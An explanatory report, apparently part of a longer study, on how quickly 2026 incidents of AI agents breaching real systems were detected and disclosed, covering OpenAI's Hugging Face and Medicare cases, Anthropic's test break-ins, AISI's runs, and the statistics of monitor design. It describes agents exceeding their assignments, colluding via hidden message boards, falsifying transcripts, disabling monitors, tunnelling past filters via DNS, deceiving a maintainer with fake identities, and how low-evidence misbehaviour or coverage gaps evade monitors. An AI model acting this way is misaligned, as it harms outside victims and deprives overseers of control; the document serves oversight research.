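The research model kept what it had learned even after the rebuild erased the old messages. According to OpenAI, the agents that found a new way to pass notes on July 8 had been in training while the earlier message board existed. OpenAI later reviewed one training run and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication had risen sharply as training went on. Training strengthens whatever earns a reward, so misbehavior that nobody notices can become more common in the next version of the model. This effect of late detection has no close parallel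 among human intruders.

OpenAI also states that in early July, the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response." Its responders had identified the board on June 27, and another team had seen it a month earlier, but the people who decided to restart the tests did not know about it. In a large organization, the responsible people may recognize a problem much later than the first employee who sees it.

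The structure of OpenAI's response probably contributed to the delay. OpenAI writes that such behavior does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognizing it can take specialists from several teams. A security engineer examining a compromised server wants to know how the intruder got in, while an alignment researcher would be more likely to ask why the model tried and whether it would try again.

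Forlini concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the test. That is true of the attack on Hugging Face but less true of the weeks before, when alerts went off on June 27 and July 5 and people investigated both. More alerts of the same kind might have led to more investigations with the same result.

The agents' reasoning was the most informative evidence, but apparently nobody was reading it at the time. OpenAI had focused its chain-of-thought monitoring on agents that write code for its staff and gave less attention to research runs like these. The agents were often explicit in their reasoning. One wrote that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond its assignment, then wrote that the task was impossible and that its peers were carrying out such attacks, and concluded that it should continue.

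None of the agents told a person, either. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting humans and found between three and six, none of which did so. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, others that they had no way to reach anyone, and at least one took its concern to the message board instead. Tips often expose workplace fraud, but there were none here, even though hundreds of agents knew about the attack and many of them recognized that it was out of bounds.

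### Whether later monitoring would have caught it

After the incident, OpenAI extended its chain-of-thought monitoring to research runs and adopted stricter rules for alerting staff. OpenAI claims that if this system had been running in July, it would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The agents wrote down their plans plainly. Wijk and colleagues found that many showed a desire to falsify the record of their actions but no interest in disguising their reasoning. Another safeguard has a second model review risky actions before an agent carries them out. In OpenAI's preliminary tests on records from the incident, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record.

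A day would also have been enough time if people had responded as they did on July 19. A shutdown starting 5 hours and 34 minutes after the page would have left more than 18 hours. But if staff had responded as they did on June 27, when they had a correct explanation and let the run continue, the page would have changed nothing. The claim is about when the monitor would have alerted someone, but OpenAI's main difficulty in June and July was what happened after the alert.

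The bigger problem is that the new monitor may have benefited from hindsight. OpenAI says it got better at finding this kind of behavior in old records after it knew what had happened. If the monitor draws on that work, it was partly designed around this incident, and its success in catching it is unsurprising. A fairer test would use an incident its designers had never seen.

OpenAI also doesn't give a false alarm rate, which matters a great deal in a test where every agent is trying to hack something. If 20,000 agents were running and a monitor wrongly flagged one in a hundred, staff would receive 200 false alarms along with the real ones. After the first few dozen, they might well start advising that runs don't need to stop.

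"More than a day" is also vague. The agents reached the internet about 76 hours before they obtained Hugging Face's data, so an alert only a little over a day ahead would have come after they had been online for about two days. By then they had also broken into a customer's system at Modal, a cloud computing company (July 9, 08:30). An alert early enough to protect Hugging Face could still have been too late for that customer.

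Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the claim. Wijk and colleagues did not see the company's report before publication, and checking it was not part of their assignment.

### The METR and Redwood investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a research group that studies the risks of advanced AI, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. OpenAI hosted them on its premises for six days in total, two at the end of July and the rest over two visits in August. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

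Investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, and that about 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. Those that did sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and a few assigned tasks to hundreds of others.

To pass a task, an agent had to submit a secret string of text that it was supposed to obtain by attacking the target program. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to generate the right string for any task. But they assumed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the strings they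 generated.

OpenAI describes the motive somewhat differently, saying the agents were trying to find or steal solutions. Both accounts have support. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main motive was the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully.

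The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but rarely showed concern about being noticed by people. They were trying to deceive a scoring program that did not exist. The nine-day delay is therefore weak evidence of how long it would take to detect an agent that tries to hide from its overseers, except that it would probably have taken longer.

Wijk and colleagues report that the agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts. But OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see.

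Understanding the incident took much longer than detecting it. On their first visit, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts and later received about 200 more, but the combined set turned out to cover only about 30 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. They did not have a nearly complete set until August 15, almost four weeks after OpenAI had connected its agents to the attack, and they discovered the falsified entries only then.

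Even with the full set of transcripts, people could read only a fraction, because many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. It made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reviewing. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception but say they might not have caught it.

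The terms of the investigation drew criticism. OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the material dated from July 7 or later. The agreed questions covered the agents' conduct but not how well the safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended or how OpenAI had handled its response. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR believes that a thorough investigation should also establish which safeguards were active.

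As a result, outsiders have examined what the agents did from July 7 to July 13, but the account of what people at OpenAI knew comes almost entirely from OpenAI. That account includes the May sighting, the advice of June 27, the restart on July 7 and the response on July 19. There is no particular reason to doubt the dates, several of which are embarrassing to the company. OpenAI's explanations deserve more caution, since the company had an interest in how they read.

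OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' text, and it limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the places they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that some of their drafting decisions were influenced by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, praised their work but called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an accident, if necessary by law. No law currently requires such access. The newsletter Platformer points out that OpenAI let the outside researchers in voluntarily and was not required to publish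 this much detail.

Another LessWrong essay, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, objects that OpenAI's report contains almost no direct quotations from the models' reasoning and none of its employees' reasoning. The second omission matters more for detection. The agents' thoughts on June 27 can be at least partly recovered from stored records, but only the on-call staff can explain why they thought the run could continue, and OpenAI has not published their account.

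## Breaches by AI agents that were found weeks or months later

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began searching its own test records for anything similar. Within a day it found that Claude had broken into three organizations, in incidents dating back to April. Over the next two months Anthropic found a fourth case, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed another breach, and Australia announced that an OpenAI agent had hacked a government health website in June.

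These cases involve two delays. The first runs from the agent's act until its developer learns of it, and is the detection latency that matters for stopping the agent. The second runs from the developer's discovery until the victim learns of it. The developer can shut the agent down without telling anyone, including the victim, who needs to know about a flaw to repair it.

| Incident (all 2026) | Act | Developer or tester noticed | Victim told | Made public |
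|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Anthropic incident | January, day not stated | August, day not stated | Not stated | September 9 |
| First three Anthropic incidents | Earliest in April, days not stated | July 24 | July 27 (one victim later) | July 30 |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24 |
| OpenAI, test by the contractor Irregular | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | August 4 |
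| Meta, test by Irregular | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | August 5 |
| UK AI Security Institute tests | July 25–28 | July 28 | Not stated | August 4 |

Google's Gemini has also been involved in disclosed incidents of this kind, according to *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026), which gives no dates or details.

### The Medicare portal

The government agency Services Australia runs a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In June, OpenAI assigned research on medical spending to an internal agent that lacked the safeguards on its public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. Then, at around 4 or 5 a.m. on June 19 in eastern Australia (June 18 in the United States), it found a way to make the Medicare site's server carry out instructions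 sent through the public reporting page.

OpenAI says the agent read parts of the site's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the Australian defence minister said the site holds only aggregated data.

The later dates come from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) lists the dates in order. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, 54 days after the breach, during a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs." The team may have noticed it somewhat earlier, so the delay in noticing was at most 54 days. The Hugging Face attack probably prompted the review, although OpenAI's statement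 in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* mentions only a search for misaligned model activity.

OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2:42 a.m. on September 10, at least 29 days after learning of the breach. It attributes the delay to "validating and investigating the facts." The email reported a "security vulnerability" and went to a mailbox for tips from the public, where nobody saw it for 35 and a half hours. Staff began checking the claim on Monday, September 14, and confirmed the flaw the next day. The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials heard of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on September 24, 97 days after the breach.

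Albanese complained mainly about the delay in reporting the breach. But up to 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email passed before OpenAI itself noticed. Services Australia did not notice the breach in that time, and Albanese said investigators would examine why. He said the site had blocked the agent before the agent found a way around the block. Blocked requests often leave entries in a server's logs, but evidently no one at the agency acted on any.

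The 29 days still carried a risk. Staff could confirm the flaw on September 15, so it must have been open all summer. For at least four weeks, OpenAI knew how to get into a government server through a flaw the government did not know about, and anyone else who found the flaw could have used it.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins that the company found in a July search. All three happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of AI models, had built the exercises. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left internet access open.

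In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs, took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it, including a scanner at a security company, and Claude used credentials from that scanner to get further into the company's systems. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

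Someone reading the transcripts at the time would have seen ample evidence of the breaches. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 wrote in its chain of thought that the company was real. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour, but Anthropic did not learn of the upload until its search in July.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the delay to how little monitoring its tests received. Like OpenAI, the company monitored the coding agents its staff use, and it watched some high-risk tests in real time. For most tests, it ran only an automated review of a sample of transcripts afterwards. Of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic later searched, six were involved in the three incidents. A random sample of 1 percent would have had about a 6 percent chance of including at least one of them.

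The transcripts would also have been hard to interpret. A model is supposed to break into machines during a hacking exercise, so a successful attack on a real company looks much like passing the exercise.

Anthropic began looking for signs of internet access on July 23, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It sent notices to the victims on July 27. The two organizations it first reached had noticed nothing.

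The fourth incident was the oldest and the last to be found. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during another exercise from the same contractor. The July search had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while collecting transcripts for an independent investigation by METR. It might otherwise have continued to believe that there were only three incidents.

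Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for public internet addresses and similar signs flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring, though a Claude model was judging the conduct of Claude models. In a separate test, one of Anthropic's newer monitors missed the PyPI incident because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

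According to Anthropic's summary, the model in the January incident broke into outside systems after it tried and failed to abort its task. An attempt to quit is unusual in a test and easy to search for. If the attempt had triggered an alert, somebody might have opened the transcript in January.

Anthropic changed its explanation of these acts 47 days after discovering them. In July it described them as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because it thought the models believed they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had read the evidence in a biased way, dismissing considerable signs that the internet was real. It also conceded that it should not have made strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they had written. The change affects the response, because closing an internet connection fixes an operational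 failure but does little about recklessness or biased reasoning.

### One contractor's tests, several developers

The same fault in Irregular's test environment affected other companies' models. On August 4, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had exploited a flaw in a real website during an Irregular exercise, after mistaking the site for a fictional target of the same name. Hamit (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*, describes this breach as separate from the Hugging Face attack but does not say when it happened.

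Meta's disclosure followed on August 5. According to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*, the company said a misconfiguration by Irregular had let one of Meta's models reach the internet, where it exploited a flaw in another firm's service. Meta learned of the breach from Irregular. Griffin and Metz identify the model as Muse Spark 1.1 in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*.

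Meta did not say when the breach happened, when Irregular reported it or whether the victim knew. Anthropic says it detected the misconfiguration in late July and notified Irregular, which had been unaware of it, on July 27. Irregular therefore probably told Meta during the nine days before Meta's announcement. If so, Meta told the public within nine days of finding out, but it could have taken anywhere from days to months to notice the breach.

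Hugging Face discovered a problem first, followed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Irregular and finally Meta. Each later company learned of its own problem because another had found one, much as SolarWinds' customers did. Before July 23, several of the best-funded AI developers had used the contractor's tests, and none had noticed that the tests allowed internet access.

### The UK institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a comparable incident within days. It was testing seven models in 122 runs of a hacking challenge. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions, in 10 runs, that went beyond the test and targeted real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

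In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure one maintainer into approving the change. When someone publicly objected, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

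These actions took place between July 25 and July 28. On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team started reading the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious proposal. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. The first act therefore went unnoticed for between two and three and a half days, depending on the hour it occurred.

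AISI's security team noticed the traffic through general monitoring, not by watching these tests for misconduct. AISI acknowledges that a monitor built to follow the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behavior sooner. The detection was also partly luck, because the agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, and Tor traffic is conspicuous on an office network. The same messages sent over an ordinary connection might not have set off the alert.

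AISI's quick response owed more to how its staff followed up. OpenAI's staff traced a suspicious scan to a test on June 27 and let the run continue. AISI's staff had an equally ambiguous signal, because agents in a hacking test with open internet access may have harmless reasons to send data out, but they read the transcript at once and found the explanation. Close reading was also much less work for AISI, which had 122 runs to check, while OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents.

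The software project was protected whether or not AISI noticed anything. A maintainer refused the code, and someone else who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. The public challenge must have come while the agent was still running, since the agent reacted to it. The people involved did not need to know that an AI was behind the proposal. New code has no effect on such a project until a maintainer approves it, so a slow review only delays the code. The Medicare server, by contrast, carried out the agent's instructions as they arrived. AISI warns that the margin of safety was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant.

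### Noticing and telling

The following table gives the intervals for the cases with enough dates to calculate them. The ranges reflect dates that lack a day, since an incident dated only "April" could have happened anytime from the 1st to the 30th.

| Incident | Act to noticing | Noticing to telling the victim | Act to publication | What prompted discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Anthropic incident | 182–242 days | Not stated | 221–251 days | Collecting transcripts for METR |
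| Earliest of the first three Anthropic incidents | 85–114 days | 3 days | 91–120 days | A search after the Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 97 days | A retrospective review |
| AISI tests | 2–3.5 days | Not stated | 7–10 days | An alert about Tor traffic |

The Medicare breach and the earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents took about equally long to become public, for different reasons. Anthropic was unaware of its incident for almost all of that time, then told its victims within three days. OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach sooner but took at least 29 days to send an email. A single figure for the time from breach to disclosure would hide this difference. Better monitoring shortens the delay in noticing a breach, but the delay in reporting it depends on how a company decides whom to tell and when.

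Part of OpenAI's delay may have been unavoidable. It had to sort through a much larger set of records than Anthropic did in July, and a false report of a government breach would have caused trouble. But when OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, it told the company the same day. Hugging Face was already investigating, so OpenAI had little to gain by waiting. Services Australia did not know about its breach, so the timing was up to OpenAI.

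Some incidents might never have become public without the press. Reuters reported around the start of September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and many other sites. OpenAI had chosen not to disclose this until then, according to a later Reuters report carried by Mint, *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. Meta issued its statement hours after the news site The Information reported the company's breach. Anthropic's August 31 post on its security changes discusses the July incidents at length but doesn't mention the fourth, which the company had found that month. The exact day of the discovery isn't stated, so Anthropic may still have been checking the incident.

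Governments can also be slow to disclose breaches. Australia announced the Medicare breach two weeks after receiving OpenAI's email, and in some of the tabled messages, officials worried that OpenAI would make the breach public before they were ready.

When the developer is the one who would shut the agent down, the delay in noticing a breach matters more for deterrence than the delay in telling others. The delay in telling others matters when the threat depends on someone else, such as a regulator that can suspend the developer's tests or a court that can punish it for carelessness, because they learn of a breach only when the developer or a journalist reports it.

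### What the intervals measure

According to Anthropic, none of the models in its four incidents tried to conceal what it had done, yet the longest delays in the table were among these incidents. An agent that edited its posts and used false identities was discovered in about three days. Monitoring explains the difference in delays better than the agents' skill does, which fits the figures on human intruders.

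The delays are also very long compared with the breaches themselves. Each run in Anthropic's four incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. A weekly review of every transcript would have cut the delay from months to days, but it would still have come too late to stop any of the runs.

The measured delay in finding a breach depends heavily on when someone decided to search. Anthropic found an April 15 break-in on July 24, a delay of 100 days. If OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack a month later, the delay would probably have been about 130 days, even if the agent's behavior and Anthropic's monitoring had been the same. Without the attack, the search might not have happened in 2026 at all. The delays are therefore closer to how old each incident was when a one-off search took place than to a normal detection time. They also describe practice before August 2026, and both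 Anthropic and OpenAI have since extended their monitoring.

The cases are very few and not independent. All four of Anthropic's incidents, Meta's and one of OpenAI's happened in exercises built by the same contractor. An average detection time across the cases would mostly reflect how long the industry took to notice one badly configured environment.

Almost every date comes from the company whose agent misbehaved. The Medicare documents are a partial exception, because parliament obtained the government's side of the correspondence, but the dates of the breach and its discovery still come only from OpenAI. Companies also decide what counts as an incident. AISI found unsanctioned acts in 8 percent of its runs, while Anthropic's July search found break-ins in about one run in 23,500. Much of that gap comes from different conditions, since AISI's agents all had open internet access. But AISI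 also counted failed attempts and minor acts, whereas Anthropic reported only successful break-ins. Anthropic's search would probably have found more incidents if it had used AISI's threshold.

An unknown number of breaches remain undiscovered, and leaving them out makes the recorded delays too short, as it does with human intruders. A company can easily miss a case even when it is looking, as Anthropic did in its first search. AISI is now auditing its past tests for behavior it may have missed, and Albanese said that the OpenAI agent may have affected three other Australian health websites. Developers that have not searched their records have no breaches to report. Their victims are unlikely to report them either, because neither Services Australia nor the two organizations that Anthropic first contacted knew of a break-in until the developer told them.

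## Automated monitors: how fast they can alert a person

Most of the breaches AI agents committed in 2026 stayed hidden because nobody read the transcripts that recorded them. An automated monitor can read every transcript at any hour and costs far less than a person. But its alert still has to reach someone who understands it and can stop the agent. In OpenAI's best-documented recent case, that took much longer than the monitoring itself.

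### From an agent's action to a person's phone

Suppose an agent on a long programming task logs in with someone else's password. The software that runs the agent records the command, its result and any chain of thought, and passes this record to the monitor. The monitor typically follows written instructions about what to look for. If it rates the record as suspicious enough, it raises an alert, and another program decides whom to notify and how urgently. That person gets a phone call and reads the record to find out what the agent did.

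The longest delay can come before the monitor starts reading. If it reads only finished runs, a harmful act goes unexamined until the run ends. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of work, so an act at a random point in them would have gone unexamined for 5 to 17 hours on average. A monitor that reads new material every ten minutes cuts the average delay to five minutes, but each reading covers only part of the run. Downloading a file may look harmless until the agent sends it somewhere an hour later. The monitor therefore has to reread earlier material, which takes more computing power.

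A model can check a single command in seconds. But some transcripts run to millions of tokens, and thousands of agents may produce them at once. If transcripts arrive faster than the monitor can read them, the backlog grows until the agents slow down or the operator adds hardware. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company is putting significantly more computing power into monitoring chains of thought to intervene sooner.

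People can't read every alert immediately. An urgent one can wake an engineer at night, while a less urgent one may sit in a list until Monday. Whoever opens an alert then has to decide whether it is real. This is easy if the agent wrote down its plan and hard if the suspicious act resembles the agent's assigned task, as the network scan did on June 27.

When a company other than the model's developer runs the agent, the alert also has to pass between the two companies. OpenAI sends safety alerts about its models to its business customers' software. An alert identifies the request and may name a category of problem, but it contains no transcript and sometimes gives no reason, so the customer has to check its own records to learn what happened. An alert can also report that OpenAI has paused the request, but OpenAI warns that this does not confirm that the agent has stopped or that anyone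 has reversed its earlier actions. If the customer has not set up its software to forward these alerts to someone's phone, they may arrive without anyone seeing them.

### Checking an action before or after it happens

Blocking review checks an action before the agent takes it, and after-the-fact review checks it once it is done. Blocking review can prevent harm, but it makes the agent wait. Suppose an agent takes 170 actions an hour, or about one every 21 seconds. If a monitor needs five seconds to approve each action, the agent manages about 137 an hour, a fifth fewer. If a person has to approve each one and needs two minutes, the agent manages about 25 an hour.

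Developers therefore make agents wait for review only before certain actions. In OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, Auto-review uses a second model to examine any action that requires elevated permissions. It then either blocks the action or asks the user to confirm it. If one action in 20 needs this check, five-second reviews slow the agent by about 1 percent. Business Today's *OpenAI's AI agents disabled safeguards meant to monitor them* reports that OpenAI requires Auto-review when its own staff use Codex.

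Blocking review is especially useful for protecting the monitoring itself, because a monitor that an agent has switched off cannot raise an alert. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, describes how OpenAI's agents weakened an internal monitor and turned off alerts. OpenAI then extended Auto-review to block such attempts.

Selective blocking misses harm from actions that need no special permission. An agent that is allowed to read a customer list and send email can leak the list without triggering a review. After-the-fact review can cover these actions because the agent doesn't have to wait for it. The monitor can also spend longer on each record and see what the agent did next, which often clarifies an ambiguous step.

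The agent keeps working until someone pauses it. In this example, it takes another 170 actions if an hour passes first. That delay may be tolerable when harm accumulates slowly, but the pause comes too late if one of those actions is the decisive one.

Unread records can also accumulate. In late September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company's review of its agents' internet use involved "petabytes of agent activity logs." He admitted that the review had gone more slowly than the company would have liked, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

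In July 2026, OpenAI described a compromise for models that work on long tasks inside the company. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the monitor can pause a session after a suspicious action, and the user then reviews it and decides whether the model may continue. The user knows the assignment and may recognize a problem quickly, but also wants the work finished and may not see why a strange login matters. A security specialist would be more likely to see why, but would first have to find out what the agent was supposed to do.

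### OpenAI's targets and what its monitors cover

On August 18, OpenAI announced two time limits that it set after the Hugging Face attack (Fortune, 2026). Its monitoring system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the training run or test.

According to OpenAI's report of August 26, the 30 minutes for notification are a goal and start when the monitor surfaces the activity. No target covers the time between the agent's act and that point, so OpenAI could meet both limits and still learn of an act days late. OpenAI says the most severe alerts, such as those for crossing a critical security boundary, trigger an urgent call to staff at any hour.

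The pause rule could have stopped the agents on July 19 before they read OpenAI's stored secrets. They began reading them two hours and 40 minutes after the alert. Even if staff had taken the full 30 minutes for notification and another 30 for checking, the pause would have come an hour and 40 minutes before the reading began.

The rule also requires staff to show that an alert is false before they let a severe case continue. The June 27 alert was accurate, and staff let the run continue. Whether the rule would stop a similar run depends on how staff interpret "false" in a test where hacking is the assignment.

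OpenAI is also building a system that ends a test if nobody responds to an alert within a short time. The company's long-term goal is to shut down severe cases without a human decision. Containment would no longer have to wait for a person to understand the alert, but a false alarm could end a costly training run before anyone had reviewed the alert.

Before the attack, OpenAI monitored chains of thought in many of its most advanced training runs and in "a significant majority" of its internal use of coding agents. Anthropic's monitoring had similar gaps before August. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship it released in September, it requires monitoring whenever they use tools.

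Even a small gap in coverage can matter more than the monitor's speed. Suppose a monitor covers 90 percent of agents' work and people learn of misbehavior there within an hour, while misbehavior in the other 10 percent goes unnoticed for 100 days. The median delay is one hour, but the average is about ten days. An agent looking for a place to misbehave would care about the unmonitored tenth.

OpenAI has published little about how much its monitors catch. In July, it reported replaying a small set of internal tasks in which a model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. In one of the missed cases, the model found that a computing resource had disappeared and began logging in to other machines assigned to the same user. It also tried, without success or good reason, to get into other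 employees' machines.

Calling this unauthorized access to neighboring machines low severity is reasonable if the label describes the damage done. But the access deserves more attention as an early warning, because a serious intrusion can begin the same way. The replay also used only misbehavior that OpenAI already knew about, and the company's claim about the July attack has the same weakness.

### September 20: a fast alert and a slow shutdown

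On Sunday, September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around the restrictions on its internet access. It was the first such incident since OpenAI strengthened its security after the July attack, and so the first public test of the new measures.

The agent had to find information about a blog post's author, using a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it guessed that the question came from BrowseComp, a public test of how well agents find obscure information, and looked for the answer in the test's files. It then tried to contact a public chatbot, but a filter blocked the request.

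The filter did not fully cover DNS, the service that translates website names into numerical addresses, and the agent found that it could send questions to the chatbot through it. The agent sent a test question, received the reply that the capital of France is Paris, and sent 18 more questions, according to Business Standard's account of OpenAI's report.

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. A three-minute response on a Sunday suggests that OpenAI's round-the-clock notification worked. An automatic system that should then have stopped the run failed, and staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgment.

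| Interval | Hugging Face attack, July | September 20 | OpenAI's target since August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful act to alert | 8.3 days | Within 15 minutes | None |
| Alert to a person's acknowledgment | Not stated | 3 minutes | Notification within 30 minutes |
| Alert to the start of the shutdown | 5 hours 34 minutes | About 2 hours 33 minutes | A pause within 30 minutes of notification, unless the alert is false |

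The alert and its acknowledgment together took at most 18 minutes, about a tenth of the time until the run stopped. An agent taking 170 actions an hour would have taken about 50 actions before anyone acknowledged the alert and another 425 before the shutdown. A monitor twice as fast would have saved only a few minutes.

OpenAI says the failure of the automatic system led to confusion about whether the run should have stopped. People who expect a machine to end dangerous runs may assume a run is safe because it is still going. In July, AISI's staff decided themselves whether to stop runs and ended every run within an hour of its alert, although they had far fewer agents to deal with. OpenAI's August report had promised regular automated checks of whether its controls work. A drill that deliberately raised an alert in a harmless run and checked whether the run stopped might have revealed the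 fault.

The delay did little damage this time. OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones, and the training process already penalized the behavior, so it was not rewarded during the extra hours. The same two-and-a-half-hour delay could have done much more damage if an agent had been trying to copy itself to outside machines.

OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the training run was safe enough to conduct, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The agent disproved the first assumption. The 15-minute figure applies only to an attempt that the monitor caught. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), an article that appears to be machine-written, reports that a later review found other attempts by the same method that the monitor had not flagged.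 If any of those succeeded, the second assumption was also wrong.

OpenAI abandoned the model in question and later paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

### The statistics of quickest detection

A monitor could raise an alert sooner by requiring less evidence, but it would also raise more false alarms. Statisticians have long studied this trade-off in problems such as detecting when a factory machine starts producing faulty parts. E. S. Page proposed a method in 1954, and Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, when false alarms are rare, no other method can do much better.

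Page's method keeps a running score. For each action, the monitor asks how probable the action would be if the agent were misbehaving (*p*₁) and how probable it would be if the agent were working normally (*p*₀). It then updates the score *S*:

*new S* = max(0, *S* + ln(*p*₁ / *p*₀))

Actions more typical of misbehavior raise the score, and normal ones lower it, though never below zero. The monitor sounds an alarm when the score reaches a fixed threshold. A threshold of ln(*N*) guarantees an average of at least *N* normal actions between false alarms.

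For example, suppose that 2 percent of a normal agent's actions open files outside its assigned folder, compared with 10 percent of a misbehaving agent's. Opening such a file adds ln(0.10/0.02), or about 1.61, to the score, and any other action subtracts about 0.085. A misbehaving agent's score therefore rises by about 0.084 per action on average. If *N* is a million, the threshold is 13.8, and opening nine outside files in a row would set off the alarm.

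Let *E* be the average rise per action once misbehavior has begun, which measures how much evidence each action carries. The shortest achievable delay is then roughly

*delay in actions* ≈ ln(*N*) / *E*

The table gives the delay when *N* is a million and the agent takes 170 actions an hour.

| Evidence per action (*E*) | Actions until the alarm | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 13.8 | 1 | 21 seconds |
| 0.1 | 138 | 49 minutes |
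| 0.001 | 13,800 | 81 hours |

The last row describes an agent whose misbehavior looks almost normal. In the file example, *E* falls to about 0.001 if the misbehaving agent opens outside files in 2.7 percent of its actions instead of 10 percent. An alarm would then take more than three days. The longest of Anthropic's runs involved about 34 hours of work, so a monitor that started from zero with every new run would probably never catch the agent. Adding up scores across copies of a model could help. If 50 copies misbehaved in the same way, together they would take the 13,800 actions needed for an alarm in a little over an hour and a half. But if only one of the 50 misbehaved, the normal actions of the other 49 would outweigh the evidence against it.

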